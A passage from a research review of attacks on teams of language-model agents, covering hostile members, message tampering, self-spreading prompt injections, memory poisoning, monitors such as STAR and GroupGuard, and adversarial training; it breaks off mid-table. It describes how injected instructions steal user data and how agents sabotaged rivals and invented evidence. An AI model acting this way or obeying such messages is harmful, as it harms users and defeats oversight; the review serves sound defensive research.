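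To counter these attacks, Luo and colleagues propose STAR, which has a language model check every message sentence by sentence. The model marks each sentence as true or false, assigns a confidence value to that judgment and corrects the false sentences. STAR then adds up the confidence values for an agent's false sentences. If the total passes a threshold, STAR puts the corrections into the agent's message and ignores the agent's final vote.

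Against cooperating attackers, STAR raised the average success rate from 30% to 70% but used about twice as many tokens. The rate was 42% without the corrections and 63% without the exclusion from voting. These results fit the voting example, in which the hostile member's arguments do more harm than its vote.

Some of the improvement may come from the checker's own knowledge, because a checker that can tell which sentences are false can often answer the question itself. If so, STAR would help least on questions that are hard for the checker. STAR caught more than 70% of the hostile members in every setting, but that figure leaves out any honest members it wrongly flagged.

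Hostile members can also fail to coordinate. In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) built 300 attacks on four-agent teams in fields such as finance and law, and tried them on ten models. One type of attack counted as a success only if two hostile members each used a harmful tool. In teams built with the AutoGen framework, both did so in at most 16% of cases for 29 of the 30 combinations of model and team design.

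These teams almost never refused to collude. Often one of the two hostile members did its part while the other did not, so a low rate of completed collusion does not show that the teams resisted it. When GPT-4o agents took turns in a fixed order, both hostile members used their tools in 6% of cases, but at least one did in 48%. If either action is harmful by itself, the 48% figure is the better measure of the danger.

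Kavathekar and colleagues also tested an agent that took no harmful action itself and relied only on persuasive language. It failed with every model and every team design, which seems to contradict the results on voting. The difference may come from the tasks. Luo's attackers only had to change an answer the team was already debating, while this agent had to get the other agents to do something the user hadn't asked for.

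### Faulty work that others build on

Many teams divide a job into stages instead of voting, so an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured this in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, using two automatic methods to create a faulty member.

AutoTransform rewrites an agent's profile, the instructions that define its role. A language model works out the agent's task from the profile, lists ways to get that task wrong without the other agents noticing, and writes a new profile in which the agent keeps its role but makes such mistakes. AutoInject leaves the profile unchanged and inserts errors into the agent's messages before the other agents read them. The experimenter can choose how many messages contain errors and how much of each message is wrong. By default, AutoInject alters a fifth of the lines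 or sentences in every message.

Huang and colleagues applied both methods to six existing systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, with one faulty agent at a time. The tasks were writing code, solving trick arithmetic problems, translating, and judging which of two texts was better. All scores ran from 0 to 100.

| Team structure | How the agents communicate | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
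| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7 |
| Flat | Agents exchange messages as equals | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent oversees others that talk to each other | 5.5 |

The order was the same for both models and both methods. The size of the hierarchical teams' advantage is less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives their losses as 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods. Also, only two systems represented each structure, and these differed in other ways.

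Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the higher-level agent, which sees several versions of an answer and can spot a bad one. If so, duplicated work may explain the result as much as hierarchy does. In one hierarchical system, the faulty agent was one of two debaters in front of a judge, while in the linear systems it was the programmer whose code all the other agents depended on.

Hierarchy also makes the agent at the top a more valuable target. In one of the linear teams that Huang and colleagues tested, the code score was 22.0 when the product manager was faulty and 26.8 when the programmer was. They did not test a faulty judge in a hierarchical team. *TAMAS* also provides little evidence that central control helps. An agent that returned false, arbitrary or missing results succeeded in an average of 44% of cases in AutoGen teams with a central coordinator, and 47% in two designs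 without one.

These averages are rough, because deciding whether such an attack has succeeded often requires judgement. Kavathekar and colleagues compared their automatic judge with human labels, using a score that penalises both missed and false successes. The judge scored 100% on prompt injection, where success depends on whether a particular tool was used, but only 80% on faulty members.

Errors did the most damage when they were hard to notice. In Huang's coding tests, code that ran but did the wrong thing caused more harm than code with broken syntax, which the other agents noticed more easily. Putting errors in more messages did more damage than putting more errors in each message. When the share of wrong lines in a message rose from 40% to 60%, three systems improved because the errors became so obvious that other agents asked for corrections. A comment claiming that a bug was already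 fixed could make agents in all six systems accept code that was still wrong.

Some teams did better with planted errors than without them. A reviewer that spotted a planted error would send the code back, and the programmer would then also fix an error that was already there. The largest gain was 12.1%, in a debating team that judged texts.

Huang and colleagues propose two defenses. The "Challenger" adds to every agent's profile an instruction to question the work it receives. The "Inspector" is an extra agent that reads all messages and corrects them. In a three-agent coding team, AutoTransform lowered the score from 76.2 to 43.3. The Challenger alone brought it back to 70.7, the Inspector alone to 74.4, and the two together to 75.0. Against AutoInject, using both raised the score from 40.9 to 73.8.

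Luo and colleagues retested this combination against their two cooperating attackers. It raised the success rate by an average of 31 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only 4 with Qwen-Plus and GPT-5-Nano. The pattern was similar when the attackers worked separately, so cooperation does not explain the poor results. The type of task might explain them, because an agent can check a program by following what it does but may have no way to check a false claim in a quiz.

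Members can also produce faulty work by accident. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) is about stopping "rogue" agents that are confused rather than hostile. In its main game, two agents have to find a culprit in a line-up. One knows what the culprit looks like and the other knows what the suspects look like. Any accusation, right or wrong, ends the game.

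A monitor uses the probabilities that an agent assigns to different suspects to estimate the game's chance of success. One of its signals is entropy, which measures uncertainty. An agent that assigns equal probability to two suspects has an entropy of 1 bit, while an agent that is 99% sure of one of them has about 0.08 bits. If the estimate falls too low, the software clears the conversation and the agents start again.

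With Qwen-2.5-72B, one restart raised the success rate from 59.8% to 70.1%, and a second raised it to 72.2%. The average game grew from 24 turns to 32 with one restart and 43 with two. Making only the uncertain agent repeat its turn did not help (success fell slightly, to 56.6%), presumably because the misleading messages were still in the conversation. When Barbi and colleagues examined 50 alarms from another model, 48% involved false information and 24% had no visible cause.

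The method can miss sabotage because a hostile member may be certain of the wrong answer it intends to give, and so show no uncertainty. A restart also leaves that member in the team. The monitor might detect the confusion a hostile member causes in honest ones, but Barbi and colleagues did not test this.

### Delay

A hostile member may prevent a group from reaching a decision even if it cannot persuade the others. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of language-model agents try to agree on a number. Even without hostile members, the groups did not agree reliably, although the agents had no reason to prefer any particular number. Larger groups did worse.

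Adding a few hostile members reduced agreement further. Most failed groups ran out of time or stopped getting closer to agreement, and few settled on a number that an attacker had subtly corrupted. So delay may be easier to cause than a wrong answer, at least in a group that already struggles to agree. It is also harder to trace to an attacker, because honest groups stall too.

Computer scientists worked out defences against this long before language models. According to a classical result, a group of *N* agents can reach agreement despite *B* hostile ones if

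$$N \ge 3B + 1$$

A team therefore needs at least four agents to tolerate one hostile member and seven to tolerate two. By this rule, the five-agent teams with two hostile members in Tao's and Luo's experiments were too small to guarantee agreement. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that language-model agents often fail to agree even when the group satisfies the rule.

The paper's remedy is to put a classical filter around each agent. Such filters typically discard the most extreme values an agent receives before the agent averages the rest. Suppose three honest agents propose 40, 42 and 44, and a hostile one proposes 900. Discarding the highest and lowest values lowers the average from 256.5 to 43.

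A hostile agent that proposes a new number every round could prevent an unprotected group from ever agreeing. If enough members are honest, a filter that discards extreme proposals keeps each average within the range of the honest ones, so the group can converge. Such a filter restored agreement when every agent could communicate with every other, and a local version improved agreement in suitable networks with fewer connections. The filter works because numbers can be ranked from lowest to highest. A team debating the wording of a contract has no equally simple way to discard extremes.

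Hostile members can also cause delay by contradicting each other. In one of the *TAMAS* attacks, two agents with similar jobs give conflicting information so that the team either never finishes or produces something harmful. This attack succeeded in 4% to 32% of cases in the AutoGen teams. Defences can also slow a team down. The restarts used by Barbi and colleagues made games 1.4 to 1.9 times as long, and a hostile member that learned to set off the monitor could waste the team's time. Their limit on the number of restarts would also limit this abuse.

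### Loss of trust between honest members

Tao and colleagues describe two attacks on trust. In "targeted suppression", the hostile members keep criticising one honest agent, whether or not it is right, until the others discount its views. In "group exclusion", they reject everything outsiders say, to divide and paralyse the team.

With DeepSeek-V3.1, these attacks led teams to wrong answers in 43% and 44% of cases, compared with 46% for false consensus. Group exclusion was especially effective on programming tasks, where it reached 61% with one model. But Tao and colleagues measured only whether the team's answer was wrong, not whether honest members still distrusted one another on the next task, which could be the more lasting harm.

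Their defence, GroupGuard, looks for suspicious relationships within the team. An auditing agent labels each message as support, questioning or plain information, and records who directed it at whom. It then calculates what share of the reactions to each agent are supportive. Suppose an agent's share drops from 8 in 10 to 3 in 12, it receives far more criticism than its colleagues, and most of this criticism comes from the same two members. GroupGuard then treats those two as suspects.

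GroupGuard next gives the suspects a multiple-choice test with options that range from harmless to malicious. The test uses questions that hostile and honest agents answered differently in simulations. If a suspect fails, GroupGuard permanently blocks its messages to the other agents. Average detection accuracy ranged from 71% to 88%, depending on the attack and the model. A rival method that needs labelled training data came within three percentage points of GroupGuard in every comparison.

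The test is an important safeguard because two honest agents who agree with each other and object to a popular mistake can look like conspirators. Against false consensus with DeepSeek-V3.1, monitoring alone was 63% accurate, while monitoring followed by the test was 83% accurate. A hostile member could still learn to give harmless answers to the test. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt by imitating honest behaviour, but they have not tried GroupGuard against such attackers.

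Agents can also stop trusting each other without a hostile member. Anthropic asked three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. Every model it tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Some agents disguised their own programs as a rival's. The conflict eventually ended in a truce in 98% of runs with Mythos 5, but in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 it ended by force or never ended. A hostile member may therefore need to do very little to set honest agents against each other.

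### Why general distrust is no remedy

A developer might respond by making every agent suspicious of the others. Anthropic's experiment with four scripted scouts appears to support this. The agent that relied on the scouts received no warning that any of them might lie, but it could still find the liar because their reports overlapped and a false report would eventually contradict an honest one.

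Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. One averages all the reports, and the other ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to matching an agent that knows who the liar is. More suspicion would presumably have helped the Sonnet models, whose accuracy fell much more than Mythos 5's when lies were frequent.

A second experiment, with no hostile member, supports the opposite approach. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The evidence known to every member favoured the worse option, but individual members held facts that favoured the better one. Psychologists call this a "hidden profile", and human groups often choose the worse option because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

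Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups running other models did so in 17% to 36%, worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so the groups failed because members did not share their facts or did not give them enough weight.

A rule that discounts anyone who disagrees with two colleagues would expose the lying scout, but it would also silence the one member who knows why the popular candidate is a bad choice. Anthropic concludes that making agents more or less trusting in general would improve one result and worsen the other. Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so a single model can handle both situations, but it has to judge each claim separately. Human institutions such as courts do something similar when they give less weight to a witness with an interest in the outcome but protect a lone witness from being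 ignored.

In the hardest case, which combines the two experiments, one member reports a decisive fact that no other member has, and the fact may be invented. The team cannot verify it by comparing reports, so it has to check the source, for example by opening the document the fact supposedly came from.

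## Attacks that spread through messages and shared memory

An attacker can harm a team of agents without placing a hostile agent in it, because the honest members act on each other's messages and reuse each other's notes. The table separates three routes, but an attack can combine them. For example, an agent might save a harmful message to a file and forward it the next day.

| Route | What enters | What spreads | What it disrupts | Where it stops |
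|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering messages between honest agents | A false version of the messages to one agent | That agent's own mistaken work | Joint decisions and finished products | At a colleague who notices the mistake |
| Getting agents to pass a message on | One message, email or document | The instruction, which each agent copies or rewords | Private data, computing budgets, reputations | When too few agents accept it, or when they reach a limit on their actions |
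| Leaving false material in memory | A false statement in the notes on a finished task | The stored notes, whenever a later task retrieves them | Later decisions | When someone deletes the notes or the system stops retrieving them |

### Altering messages between honest agents

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an "agent-in-the-middle" attack. An adversarial agent intercepts every message sent to one agent by the rest of its team, and gives that agent instructions that serve the attacker's goal. After each exchange, it assesses how well its last instructions worked and writes new ones. The attacker knows the team's task but not its layout or models, and cannot access any other agent or channel.

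Depending on the test, the attack aimed to make the team either refuse to answer or produce a particular false output. For multiple-choice questions, the false output was a letter four places after the correct one, such as F instead of B. For programming tasks, it was an extra function that scans the names of the user's files. The table gives the success rates for teams built with the AutoGen framework.

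| Network | How messages travel | False answer (biology questions) | Extra function (programming) | Refusal (biology questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent passes its work to the next | 93.1% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| Tree | Lower agents confer, then report to a higher one | 40.7% | 90.5% | 93.7% |
| Complete | Every agent talks to every other | 43.9% | 92.4% | 94.9% |
| Random | The links change with each task | 51.5% | 76.8% | 89.2% |

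The chain did worst overall, as linear teams did in the experiments with faulty members. Discussion helped mainly against false answers, which other agents could check, and much less against the extra function, probably because the program still worked.

These figures understate the risk of discussion because they also depend on which agent the attacker reached. A developer who tests only one position could easily miss the most vulnerable one. In the complete network, the attacker intercepted messages to the second of three speakers. When He and colleagues moved the attack to the last speaker, the rate of false answers rose from 43.9% to 95.3%, slightly higher than in the chain. In the tree, moving the attack from a lower agent to a higher one raised the rate from 40.7% to 67.4%.

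He and colleagues also attacked two existing systems in which agents write software together. In MetaGPT, which works as a chain, the attack succeeded at least 75% of the time whichever agent they chose. In ChatDev, it succeeded 45% to 69% of the time through the two agents that take part in coding, but never through the agents that play the chief executive and the chief product officer. ChatDev fixes the goal and output of each phase, which seems to have left those two agents no way to get the function into the program.

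*Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) describes a later attack, in which a model is trained to plan inconspicuous changes to messages over several rounds. According to the paper, messages between agents often lack strong checks on who sent them and whether anyone altered them. Digital signatures, a standard security tool, would expose changes made in transit, but they would not help when an honest agent accepts a harmful message and then signs and forwards it.

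### Getting agents to pass a message on

In 2024, researchers first demonstrated malicious messages that spread from agent to agent. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) hid an instruction in an email, PDF or web page that one agent in a team would read. The instruction told the agent to abandon its task, carry out the attacker's task and copy the instruction into its output. It also included a running note that each agent could add information to.

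The note matters because the agent that reads outside documents may have no access to anything valuable. In the data-theft test, none of the three agents could have stolen the customer records alone. One read the document, a second added the records to the note, and a third wrote code to send them to the attacker.

Lee and Tiwari compared this attack with a version that lacked the copying instruction. When agents saw only part of the team's earlier messages, that version rarely got past the second agent. When all agents saw the full history, copying mattered less. It raised the success rate by about 14% with GPT-4o in most tests, but lowered it for data theft in longer chains, probably because each agent had to reproduce the instruction as well as do its part of the theft.

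The attack succeeded more often with GPT-4o than with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though GPT-4o was better at recognising it. GPT-3.5 often failed to carry out the harmful task or garbled the instruction when passing it on. A more capable model can therefore be more dangerous if it doesn't also refuse more reliably.

Other early attacks relied on stored material. Morris-II, by Cohen and colleagues, targeted email assistants that save incoming mail and retrieve it when drafting new messages. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised another assistant. Over a chain of 20 assistants, the combined rate of copying and carrying out the harmful task stayed near 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

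The Agent Smith attack, by Gu and colleagues, used altered images against agents that can retrieve pictures. Lee and Tiwari argue that it does not replicate itself, but that depends partly on how self-replication is defined. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of earlier attacks that spread through memories that store incoming text and images unchanged. The software in such systems does the copying, so the attacker doesn't need to persuade an agent to do it.

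### When an attack grows

A simple model from the study of epidemics shows when such an attack grows. Suppose that each affected agent contacts *c* others, and each of them accepts the message with probability *p*. One case then causes *R* new ones on average, where

$$R = c\,p$$

If *c* = 5 and *p* = 0.3, then *R* = 1.5 and the attack grows. After ten rounds of passing on, it has reached about 171 agents on average, including the first. Halving the probability of acceptance gives *R* = 0.75, so each round is smaller than the last. The expected total is then

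$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - R} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.75} = 4$$

In the model, halving the acceptance rate therefore reduces an unlimited outbreak to an average of four cases. An attack can keep growing only if *R* is above 1, which requires each affected agent to contact more than 1/*p* others. If *p* is one in five, the rate from the Morris-II study, each compromised assistant would have to send more than five messages.

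These are averages, and luck matters most at the start. Even when *R* = 1.5, the first agent's five contacts all refuse with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Counting later rounds, the attack dies out by chance about 32% of the time. A tester who releases one harmful message and sees it die out has therefore learned little. Three independent attempts give better evidence, because they would all die out only about 3% of the time if *R* were 1.5.

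In real networks, unlike in the model, agents contact the same agents repeatedly, which can slow an attack or help it. Growth slows once most contacts already carry the message. Lee and Tiwari observed this in a simulated town where agents talked in random pairs. Since each carrier can convert at most one other agent per turn, ten agents need at least four turns and fifty need at least six. In the simulation, the averages were 4.7 and about 10.7 turns. But repetition gives the attacker more chances. An agent that accepts 30% of the time will accept at least one of three independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

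The model also treats all agents as identical. An average acceptance rate of 0.3 could mean that half the agents accept 60% of the time and the other half never do. If agents mix freely, *R* is still 1.5, but the attack can reach only half the network. If the vulnerable agents talk mostly to each other, *R* is close to 3 within their group.

Finally, a malicious message stored in memory can survive a clean-up. Suppose *R* is 0.75 and an operator restarts each affected agent after its first five contacts. If the message remains in a file, the restarted agent may read it, accept it again and contact five more agents. That agent then causes 1.5 new cases in total, so an attack that was dying out can grow if the clean-up misses the file.

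In Lee and Tiwari's town, the spread of the harmful message also depended on memory. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, which the software chose partly by importance ratings from a language model. When the message was also written to manipulate this rating, it reached every agent. Without the manipulation, the agents stopped recalling it and the number of cases soon fell to zero.

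### Four attacks on a live platform

Microsoft Research ran its April 2026 test on agents that had been interacting with each other for weeks. A timer woke each agent every few minutes. The agents posted in a forum, sent private messages, traded goods and exchanged currency. They also voted on each other's posts, and an agent with a low score lost access to some tools.

The researchers began one attack by sending an agent a single message, framed as a relay game, with instructions to retrieve its user's private wallet data, send the data back and forward the instructions to another agent. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and circulated for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached limits on their actions. It triggered more than 100 language model calls at the users' expense.

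This worm kept spreading, but the number of new cases did not grow from step to step because each agent forwarded the message to only one other. *R* therefore could not exceed 1, even when every agent complied. If each agent had forwarded the message to two others that did not yet have it, the number of new cases would have doubled at every step.

A second attack damaged an agent's reputation. The attacker manipulated one agent into posting a false warning about another, then nudged a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Other agents invented supporting evidence, and one that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker never posted, so nothing in the thread revealed its role.

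In the fake audit, where three accounts vouched for each other, one agent named five of its real contacts and summarised its conversations with them. Another added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions, where it could influence the agent's behaviour long after the conversation ended.

The fourth attack used an honest agent as a go-between. The attacker asked it to act as an "onboarding buddy" for a second agent and report back. The go-between wrote its own friendly questions, so a filter that searched for the attacker's wording would have missed the attack. Over five messages, the second agent disclosed its user's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact.

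Some agents resisted the attacks, and a few began posting security warnings without being asked. One agent's statement on privacy became a top post, and other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Defensive habits evidently spread through the same channels as the attacks. Microsoft Research doesn't say how much these habits lowered the attacks' success rates, and the agents' earlier exposure to the attacks may explain part of the change.

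The test shows that all four attacks can work on agents in regular use, but not how often they work. The report gives a success rate only for the worm, which was six out of six. *Agents of Chaos*, another live exercise, covered a range of risks, including one agent's influence on another. Microsoft Research focused on failures that arise only when agents interact, and its platform had a market and a reputation system to attack.

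Among other measures, Microsoft Research proposes limiting how many times agents can forward a message and recording what each agent told the others. In the example with *R* = 1.5, a limit of three forwards would hold an outbreak to an average of about eight cases (1 + 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.375). The limit works only if the software can recognise the message after an agent has reworded it, so it should be used together with the records.

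### Searching for attacks nobody would think of

People had designed these four attacks by hand. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a follow-up from May 2026, Huang, Payne and colleagues used a language model to search for others. When they asked a model directly for manipulative negotiating tactics, it produced familiar ones, so they gave it 2,500 Wikipedia articles, one at a time, and had it turn each into about twelve tactics, or about 30,000 in total. The articles covered subjects as remote from trade as Soviet history and neural networks.

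They then gave each tactic to a buyer agent that was bargaining with a seller agent over coffee beans. Each bean was worth $4 to the seller and $8 to the buyer, so any price in between would benefit both. A sale below $4 counted as a failure for the seller. In one tactic, the buyer cited an invented treaty that capped the price at $2. In another, it claimed that a mathematical fault in its payment software kept it from paying more than $3.

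In 1,000 games without these tactics, a GPT-5 seller never sold at a loss. With them, it sold at a loss in 0.5% of games, compared with 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17.1% for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The increase for GPT-5 is small but unlikely to be due to chance. If the true rate without the tactics had also been 0.5%, the probability of seeing no sales at a loss in 1,000 games would have been less than 1%.

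These rates are averages over all the tactics, and an attacker would keep only the best. But the experiment involved only one buyer and one seller, so it doesn't show that such tactics spread. The follow-up also states that the April worm passed through more than 100 agents, whereas the original report describes six agents and over 100 calls to language models.

### False material in shared memory

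Many teams store notes on finished tasks and consult them on similar tasks. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, Ahn and Chang (2026) tested whether a hostile member could exploit this without direct access to the memory. Teams of three agents discussed a question for two rounds and then voted. The system stored the whole discussion if the team's answer was right, and showed the team the three most relevant stored discussions before each new question.

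The hostile member helped the team answer earlier questions correctly, but added a false statement that applied only to a particular later question. Because the team's answer was right, the system stored the false statement along with everything else. When that later question came up, the statement appeared as part of the team's own successful experience.

The table shows how often this made the team give the attacker's chosen wrong answer when it would otherwise have answered correctly.

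| Type of question | False claim made only in the final discussion | False record only, hostile member gone | False record and hostile member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step reasoning | 3.6% | 22.9% | 32.5% |
| Common misconceptions | 18.1% | 60.2% | 79.5% |
| Medical exams | 11.9% | 49.3% | 79.1% |

The same false claim was far more effective as a record in the memory than as an argument from the hostile agent. In one medical case, the honest agents refuted the claim when the hostile agent asserted it. When the claim came from the memory, an honest agent cited the evidence for the right answer but still followed the record.

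Ahn and Chang divide the attack into three steps, which shows where it can fail. The system has to store the false statement, retrieve it for the right question, and present it to a team that then believes it:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{believed} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

This gives 0.988 × 0.866 × 0.380 = 0.325 for reasoning questions and 0.985 × 1.000 × 0.803 = 0.79 for medical questions. Storage almost always succeeded. The difference came mainly from the last step, because agents can check reasoning more easily than medical facts.

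A more selective memory system, G-Memory, reduced the attack's success rate on medical questions to 39.5%, partly because it retrieved the false record only 58% of the time. In a separate test, an auditing agent reviewed the discussions afterwards for suspicious behaviour but removed nothing from the memory. An attack counted as a failure if the auditor flagged any part of it. With the basic memory, auditing cut the success rate from 32.5% to 15.7% on reasoning questions, but only from 79.1% to 67.2% on medical ones.

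The attack requires the hostile member to know in advance which question is coming, and the experiment used only multiple-choice questions. Ahn and Chang also ran each condition only once, so small differences between the figures mean little. But the gap between a record and a plain argument is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

The spread model doesn't fit this attack well, because no agent has to pass the record on and the attack still works after the agent that wrote it leaves the team. The number of bad decisions depends on how often the system retrieves the record. A correct answer is also weak evidence that the other statements in the discussion were correct, so Ahn and Chang recommend checking each contribution before the system stores or reuses it.

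### How easily spread can be stopped

The most encouraging evidence comes from Papadopoulos and colleagues, who tried hard to make harmful ideas and instructions spread. They had a language model write many versions of a message, then repeatedly kept those that spread best and had the model modify them. In their main test, two agents met, exchanged messages, and lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. Each agent that had accepted the message then met a new agent.

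The search found messages that spread steadily through agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, even when the messages led agents to delete files or run an unknown program. When agents saved the message in a file that the software loads into their standing instructions, they passed it on in 55% of meetings. When they saved it elsewhere, they passed it on in only 17%, mostly because they never mentioned it. By the 1/*p* rule, the attack needs about two contacts per agent to grow in the first case and six in the second. Preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions would therefore make it much harder for an attack to grow.

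Adding a short warning about ideas that try to spread themselves to an agent's instructions worked better still. The warning stopped nearly all spread, even when Papadopoulos and colleagues searched for new messages to overcome it. Some agents with the warning even persuaded the sender to remove the message from its files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed no warning, and refused even when the researchers had placed the message in its own instructions. But more capable models were not always more resistant, since GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5.

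Messages also changed as they spread. One that promoted American dominance became a note about depending on a type of computer system after passing through several agents. It still spread but no longer carried the attacker's idea, so a count of affected agents can overstate the harm. The search countered this by producing messages with instructions to copy them word for word, which probably also makes them easier for a filter to detect.

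The same search failed on a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents. Agents trusted public posts less than private messages and were distracted by other posts, and reposts left out the parts that made the message spread. Only a hybrid attack, which used an ordinary program to overwrite the agent's instructions, had moderate success there, on Gemini 3 Flash. In records from the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts to start such an attack but no sign of a very successful one.

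Microsoft's worm succeeded under easier conditions. It spread by private message, carried a request for one simple favour and needed only six agents to comply. Its success may therefore be weak evidence of how far a message would spread on a large public network.

As a defence, Lee and Tiwari labelled every message that came from an agent so that other agents would not mistake it for a user's request. The label did little by itself but worked well when combined with other defences. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) made four changes to the design of a six-agent system, which together cut the success rate of prompt injection from 31.2% to 4.2%. An equal proportional cut in acceptance would reduce *R* in the earlier example from 1.5 to 0.2.

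Few researchers have tested such defences. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that communication between agents was largely understudied as a point of attack. Messages that spread from agent to agent were among the threats that existing defences covered least. The warning that worked so well also describes only self-spreading ideas. A false medical note in a team's memory contains no instruction to pass it on, so the warning would give an agent no reason to suspect it.

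## Training agents against generated adversaries

A developer who has generated an adversary can use it as a training opponent. Adversarial training means training a target agent on encounters with adversaries so that it learns to resist them. The search for an adversary then becomes the inner half of a larger problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\pi,\, \pi_{\theta})}\left[ L(\tau) \right]$$

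Here θ stands for the target's adjustable parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy they produce. The inner maximisation finds the permitted adversary that harms this target most. The outer minimisation looks for the target whose worst case is least bad.

In rock-paper-scissors, the target that plays rock half the time loses 0.25 points a round to its worst opponent, who always plays paper. A target that plays each move a third of the time breaks even against everyone, and no policy has a better worst case. But it gives up the 0.25 points a round that the first target wins from someone who always plays scissors.

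Developers therefore usually train on ordinary tasks as well, and weight the two goals:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \left\{ (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}[L] + \lambda \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}[L] \right\}$$

If the ordinary opponent always plays scissors, the rock-heavy target has a loss of −0.25(1 − λ) + 0.25λ, and the even-handed one has a loss of 0. The rock-heavy target has the lower loss whenever λ is below one half, so the choice depends on how much weight the developer gives to a hostile opponent.

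### Training in turns

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a real agent, because every small change to the target would require training a new adversary. Developers usually approximate the solution by freezing the target and training an adversary against it, then freezing the adversary and training the target, and repeating.

Training the target and the adversary in turn can make them cycle through the same strategies. Suppose they play rock-paper-scissors, and each always learns the single best move against the other's current one. The target starts with rock, the adversary learns paper, the target learns scissors, the adversary learns rock, the target learns paper and the adversary learns scissors. The target's best reply is now rock again. Each step looked like progress because the new move beat the opponent's current one, but the target is still as easy to beat as it was at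 the start.

Forgetting makes cycles more likely. A neural network uses the same parameters against every opponent, so training against the latest adversary can overwrite what it learned from earlier opponents. This happened to Gleave's retrained runner, which lost its ability to play against a normal blocker.

An adversary can also be too strong to learn from. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, has the model try the same task several times and compares the attempts. Attempt *i* gets the advantage

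$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one attempt in eight succeeds, with a reward of 1, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4, so the model shifts towards what worked. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. A target that survives an attack 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 92% of groups. An adversary that never wins is just as uninformative, so training works best when the two sides are fairly well matched.

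Finally, the adversaries may be too similar. A target trained against many versions of one attack may learn to resist only that attack.

### Keeping a varied population

A stored population of adversaries addresses both cycling and forgetting. If each rock-paper-scissors player trains against the opponent's whole history of moves, the frequency of each move approaches one third. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that this procedure converges to equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. The guarantee covers only the average over the whole history, so the last policy may still be easy to exploit. It also assumes that each side finds an exact best reply every time.

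Some methods also select adversaries for variety, since stored adversaries may be similar to one another. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, trained cooperative teams for StarCraft battles. Their attackers could replace the actions of some team members, but only a limited number of times, so the team still had a chance to win. An evolutionary search kept a set of attackers that did a lot of damage and behaved differently from one another. The team trained against a selection from this set while the set continued to evolve. The resulting teams were at least as robust as those trained with rival methods.

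MAESTRO, a method in Samvelyan's thesis, varies both the opponent and the environment in two-player games. It stores a population of opponents and, for each one, a collection of environments where the learner has high regret. An opponent that is easy to beat on most racetracks may be very hard to beat on one with sharp bends, and a method that chose the hardest opponent and the hardest track separately could miss that combination.

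*Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025) trains an attacker and a team of four defenders at the same time. The defenders guard one end of a board with ten lanes. The attacker uses a limited supply of energy to create enemy units, choosing each one's lane, health, speed, damage and other traits. The units then advance by fixed rules. The attacker wins if a unit gets through or a defender dies.

After 500 games, the attacker placed a tough unit in front of a dangerous one in 98% of games and attacked on both sides at once in 94%. The defenders had learned to spread out against several threats and gather against a single serious one. Neither side developed much when its opponent acted at random. Defenders trained against a learning attacker spread out about 50 times as often per step as those trained against a random one (3.6 times in a game of 83 steps, compared with about 0.19 times in 216 steps).

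Hill's conclusion that mutual adaptation drives the complexity is plausible, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Defenders have little reason to spread out unless the attacker threatens several lanes, which a random attacker rarely does deliberately. The figures also cover only the defenders' behavior against the attacker they trained with, so they do not measure how well those defenders would resist a new one.

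### Three attempts to defend Go programs

In Go, researchers can test a defence more strictly by training a new adversary after the defence is finished. Tseng, McLean and colleagues did this in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) for three defences against the ring attack on KataGo.

| Defence | How it works | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
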